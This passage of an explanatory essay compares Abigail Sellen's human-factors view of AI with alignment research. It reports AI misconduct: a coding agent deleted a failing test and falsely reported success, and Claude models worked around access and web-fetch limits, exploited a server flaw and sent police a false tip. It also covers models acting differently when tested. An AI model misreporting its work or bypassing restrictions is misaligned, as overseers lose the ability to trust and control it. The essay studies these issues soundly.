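A larger survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), has the same weakness. Sellen was not an author, though several of her Microsoft colleagues were. In it, 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs, described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Workers also said their effort had shifted from doing the task to checking the AI's answers and fitting them into their work.

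Lee and colleagues accounted for the type of task and differences between workers, but a survey like this cannot establish that trust in AI causes people to think less. Some workers may trust it on a task because they have checked it before and found it reliable. Less effort may also reflect less drudgery rather than worse thinking. Lee and colleagues note that someone may have thought carefully about AI text before deciding to use it unedited.

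### AI as a coach or a critic

Sellen believes AI need not de-skill people and that good design can deepen their skills. She and Horvitz made this one of their design rules. They want people to learn to "speak machine", meaning to write good prompts and assess what comes back. They also want AI that users can teach, so that it adapts to their goals. They recommend thinking of AI as a coach that helps people develop skills they keep when they aren't using it.

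The first two parts of the rule mainly make people better at using AI. Coaching is the part that would protect their ability to work without it, and researchers can test whether it does by taking the AI away. *Ironies of Generative AI* offers some indirect support, citing a study in which copywriters produced worse work when AI wrote most of the text than when it only gave feedback on what they wrote.

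Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory, goes further. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), he proposes AI as a "provocateur" that challenges users to consider where their argument is weak, what they have assumed and whether the work is worth doing, instead of writing the report or drafting the email for them. For instance, a word processor could map the arguments in a document, and a spreadsheet could prompt users to state the assumptions behind a forecast.

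Sarkar's main example is a history professor who asked a chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot replied that, by general consensus, Jefferson was complex and contradictory, a champion of liberty who owned slaves. Checking facts does little to improve such an answer. He would prefer the system to map the evidence for and against it, or to raise questions about the reader's own biases.

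A system that challenges its users addresses Sellen's fear directly, because they still make the work themselves. Sarkar cites earlier research in which software that periodically asked readers critical questions lastingly improved their comprehension. A later study, *It makes you think* (2025), concluded that provocations help restore critical thinking to work done with AI. Sarkar concedes that constant criticism would frustrate users, and he leaves open how often a system should challenge them.

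The greater obstacle is that a provocateur saves people little work. Pupils who preferred the chatbot alone to the chatbot with notes most often said this was because the chatbot did the work for them. Companies that sell AI for drafting documents, including Microsoft, have little commercial reason to offer customers the harder option.

Airlines require pilots to train in simulators, and schools and employers may similarly have to require people to do some work without AI. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that pupils first discuss a text with the AI and then take notes without it. Alternatively, the software could stop pupils pasting its answers into their notes. The researchers have not tested either idea, but both would be easy to try.

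### Measuring lasting effects

De-skilling happens over months or years, and none of these studies followed people for that long. The school experiment measured what pupils remembered from a single session. It is evidence about learning something new rather than losing an existing ability.

A small randomised trial with a longer delay found no clear harm. *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports an essay-writing experiment with 50 undergraduates in December 2023. Fourteen days after the learning phase, the students did a writing task without AI. Those who had used it earlier scored 6.50 on average, and the others scored 6.23. With so few students, the result is compatible with anything from a 1.6-point advantage for the AI group to a 1.1-point disadvantage, so it does not rule out harm.

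Some conclusions depend less than others on the age of the models. If notes help because pupils have to select and rephrase, they should still help with any chatbot. But pupils could learn better or worse from the chatbot itself as models change. A newer model may explain a text better and quiz the pupil on it, but it can also complete the whole assignment, which leaves the pupil with nothing to practise.

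To detect de-skilling, researchers would need to test people's unaided ability, have some of them use AI for many months while a similar group worked without it, and then test everyone again without AI. They would also need to study different uses of AI separately, since a student who asks AI to criticise their essay gets far more writing practice than one who asks AI to write it.

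## How her approach compares with AI alignment

People can lose skills, miss errors and struggle to take over even when an AI system does exactly what they ask. Researchers in AI alignment worry that the system may do something other than what people ask. Sellen has written very little about that possibility and has not debated alignment researchers, so this comparison is based on what each side has published.

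### What Sellen has said about large risks

In the 2024 Microsoft Research interview, Sellen listed "robots taking over the world" among the extreme views about AI, along with the belief that it will solve all our problems. She likes the novelist Helen Fielding's line that nothing is as bad or as good as it seems. She also said people should take concerns about AI seriously, and that research should "steer the future" as well as predict it.

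She expects AI to spread slowly enough for people to respond. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a technology that millions of people use, and she gave social media's echo chambers as an example. But she thinks developers can spot some problems early, release products in careful steps and evaluate them as they go. She does not think the world is headed for chaos "as long as we're mindful".

This is a sensible way to deal with harms that build up gradually and visibly. It works less well for a fault that stays hidden during testing, or one that does great damage the first time it appears, and alignment researchers worry about both. Fielding's line is useful against hype, but it doesn't address how likely a disaster is.

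Sellen and Horvitz do not discuss AI systems whose own aims conflict with the user's. They come closest in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, when they allow lighter oversight where an AI's "behavior and goals are well-understood". They don't explain how anyone would understand a system's goals, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to work out.

### One false report, two explanations

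*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success. While updating a set of software tests, one agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests were converted.

Someone with Sellen's training would ask why a programmer might believe that report. At a rate of 2%, the programmer sees about 49 sessions without a serious misrepresentation for every session with one, and people are bad at catching rare failures. An alignment researcher would ask why the model wrote a false report. One possible reason is that developers often train coding agents by rewarding them when the tests pass, and deleting a failing test can earn the same reward as fixing the program.

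| | Sellen's approach | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What can fail | The person's attention, skill or trust | The system's aims |
| What must change | The interface, the job and the user's habits | The model's training |
| Main evidence | Experiments on people, accident reports, interviews | Tests of how models behave |
| What control means | The person understands the situation and can step in | The system does what people intend, even when nobody is checking |

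A screen that lists every deleted test helps the programmer catch honest mistakes as well as misleading reports, provided she reads it. Retraining the model protects even people who never check, but only against behaviour the developer has found and managed to correct.

The problems are also connected, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. A rater who overlooks an error may reward it, which can teach the model to make more errors that people overlook. Alignment researchers therefore need attentive raters, and researchers in Sellen's field have studied for decades what makes people inattentive.

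The evidence is harder to combine. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A developer can repeat such a test on every new model, but experiments on people take much longer. The chatbot used in the English school experiment on note-taking was out of date by the time the results appeared.

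But a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct or wrong. The better behaviour in real situations is reassuring, but a test score still depends partly on what the model takes the test to be about. Developers are also finding newer models harder to monitor.

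Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A good score on a safety test does not show that users will notice the model's remaining mistakes. A study of how radiologists use an AI's predictions shows how they handle ordinary errors, but they might do much worse with errors that training has made hard to spot.

### A co-pilot that accepts its role

Sellen and Horvitz write that the co-pilot must "cede ultimate control and final responsibility" to the user. This is reasonable to expect in aviation, because a human co-pilot would die in the same crash as the captain. They include "shared goals" in their description of an AI co-pilot, but a machine has no such reason to share them. Somebody has to build a system that accepts the role, and their design rules mostly assume that this has already been done.

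Minor incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show that this can go wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds, in which Claude:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
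- used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case, in which a model assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost three months later, and they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

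Under Sellen and Horvitz's rules, the restriction was the pilot's decision, and the co-pilot should have reported that it could not continue. The rules describe the failure well but could not have prevented all of it, because the limits on fetching web pages were already built into the tool and Claude found a way past them.

Anthropic said it was modifying its training, which is an alignment remedy. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access works whatever the model's aims are, but doing the same to customers' agents would make them much less useful.

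None of this resembles a robot takeover. Even in more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that its models had acted in misaligned ways but had pursued only the exercises it had set them, and in some cases had tried to stop. A system can be misaligned because it pursues its assigned task too single-mindedly, so someone who finds a robot takeover far-fetched, as Sellen seems to, still has good reason to care about alignment.

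Alignment researchers have asked when a machine would have a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a machine that tries to serve a person but is unsure what that person wants. Here is a made-up example. An agent is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its user and a 40% chance of costing her 10. Doing nothing is worth 0. The average value of each choice is:

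- **Act without asking:** 2 points (6 minus 4).
- **Ask a user who always judges correctly:** 6 points, because she approves the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad.
- **Ask a user who approves everything:** 2 points, the same as not asking.
- **Ask a user who is right only half the time:** 1 point, which is worse than not asking.

The agent has a reason to defer only if the person's judgement is good enough. It therefore has less reason to consult users who have lost their skills or stopped paying attention, which gives Sellen's work an importance she has not claimed for it. The argument does not cover an agent pursuing something other than the user's interests, because such an agent gains nothing by asking. Developers of today's models also mostly rely on training them to defer, not on a calculation like this one.

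### Harm from a system that does as people ask

Even if alignment researchers succeed and AI systems reliably do what people intend, a student who asks for an essay will get one and miss the practice of writing it. An alignment researcher could answer that a truly aligned system would serve the student's longer-term wish to learn. That is fair, but the system would then have to refuse or delay her request, and somebody would have to decide when it should.

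Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor, goes further in *AI and human agency*, arguing that the most pressing question in AI safety is "artificial influence", the many ways AI can influence people. He expects an "influence economy" in which conversational AI systems compete to affect what people buy and how they vote. He says current systems are already highly persuasive, good at reading social situations and good at forming one-sided relationships with users.

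A sales bot that talks lonely customers into buying more does what the seller intends, so whether it counts as aligned depends on whose intentions matter. Sellen's approach also has trouble with such a bot. She wants the human pilot to have the final say, but a persuasive AI co-pilot can change what the pilot wants before the decision comes up. Her warning against designing machines that seem to have an inner life partly addresses this problem, since people may be less likely to form a relationship with a machine that does not seem to have feelings.

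In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues raise a related worry about whole societies. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, since each company may replace staff because its rivals have. People who lose economic power may then find it harder to defend their political power.

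This argument is about a possible future and is difficult to test in advance. Voters could still use their influence to protect that influence, perhaps with help from well-aligned AI. But this argument still shows that Sellen's design rules have a gap, because they mostly concern one person and one system. Every remaining employee could have full control of her own AI agents while people in general gradually lost influence. Sellen does want researchers to trace AI's effects from individual tasks through to jobs, organisations and society, but a well-designed interface can do little about competition between companies.

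Researchers have started trying to measure support for human agency. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) built HumanAgencyBench, which scores AI assistants on six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. The assistants they tested showed low to moderate support for human agency. The benchmark measures what the assistant does, so it cannot show whether users keep their skills or independence.

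Alex Tamkin, of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, has proposed studying the people who use AI as well. In his talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, he argued that people could lose control even without misuse, misalignment or any model more capable than a human expert, because many fast agents working at once are hard to follow. He suggested measuring when people hand over control, how easily they can take it back and how quickly their skills decay. He also wanted to use human factors research into how many agents one person can supervise, and at what speed. Tamkin was proposing a research direction and had no results to report, but his proposal is very close to what Sellen has been asking for, and it comes from a company known for its alignment work.

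### Agents that work for a day or more

Sellen and Horvitz wrote their essay in 2023, when people mostly used AI one prompt at a time. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the Microsoft report that Sellen co-edited, Butler and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, agents would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in 21 months, but human reviewers do not speed up in the same way.

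An agent may need only an hour for work that would take a person a day. If checking the result also takes an hour, one agent keeps its reviewer busy full-time, and with a second agent, half the work goes unchecked.

A user can lose track during a much shorter absence. Simon Willison, a programmer, asked a coding agent to look into a fault and left his computer to deal with something at home. When he returned a few minutes later, the agent was opening browser windows and navigating to the faulty part of the program. He had not told it to use a browser in this way and had been fairly sure that it couldn't. He was fascinated rather than alarmed, and the agent was still working on his problem. It showed the kind of initiative that Sellen and Horvitz want in a co-pilot, but Willison did not know what it could do, and their rules on intelligibility are meant to solve that problem.

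Users are therefore unlikely to stay closely involved in every step of a long task. They can still choose the goal, set limits, require approval before anything irreversible and check a sample of the results. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) use driverless taxis to explain why people hand over the rest to AI. A taxi would be useless if the rider had to specify every action, and it has no time to consult anyone when it must avoid an accident. Chai and Railton accept that this autonomy reduces human control.

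The rider in that taxi chooses the destination, as a pilot does, but is otherwise a passenger. A button that returns control to her would not help if she has never learned to drive. Her safety depends on the engineers who built and tested the car. The longer an AI agent works alone, the more its user is like this rider, and the more the user's control depends on alignment having worked.

According to GeekWire, Microsoft expects employees to become "agent bosses" who oversee AI workforces the way managers oversee people now. Managers can leave their staff alone for a day partly because employees have reputations and jobs to lose. An AI agent has neither, so a boss needs some other reason to trust it as much.

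Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, a separate division from Sellen's laboratory, connects human control with alignment in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published in November 2025. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, and Suleyman wants any such system to serve people and stay within limits. He prefers AI built for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, to a system with broad autonomy. He shares Sellen's view that people should stay in charge, but he considers getting a machine to accept human control an unsolved problem. Limiting autonomy would make the problem easier, though it would also rule out some of the long-running agents that technology companies, including Microsoft, want to sell.
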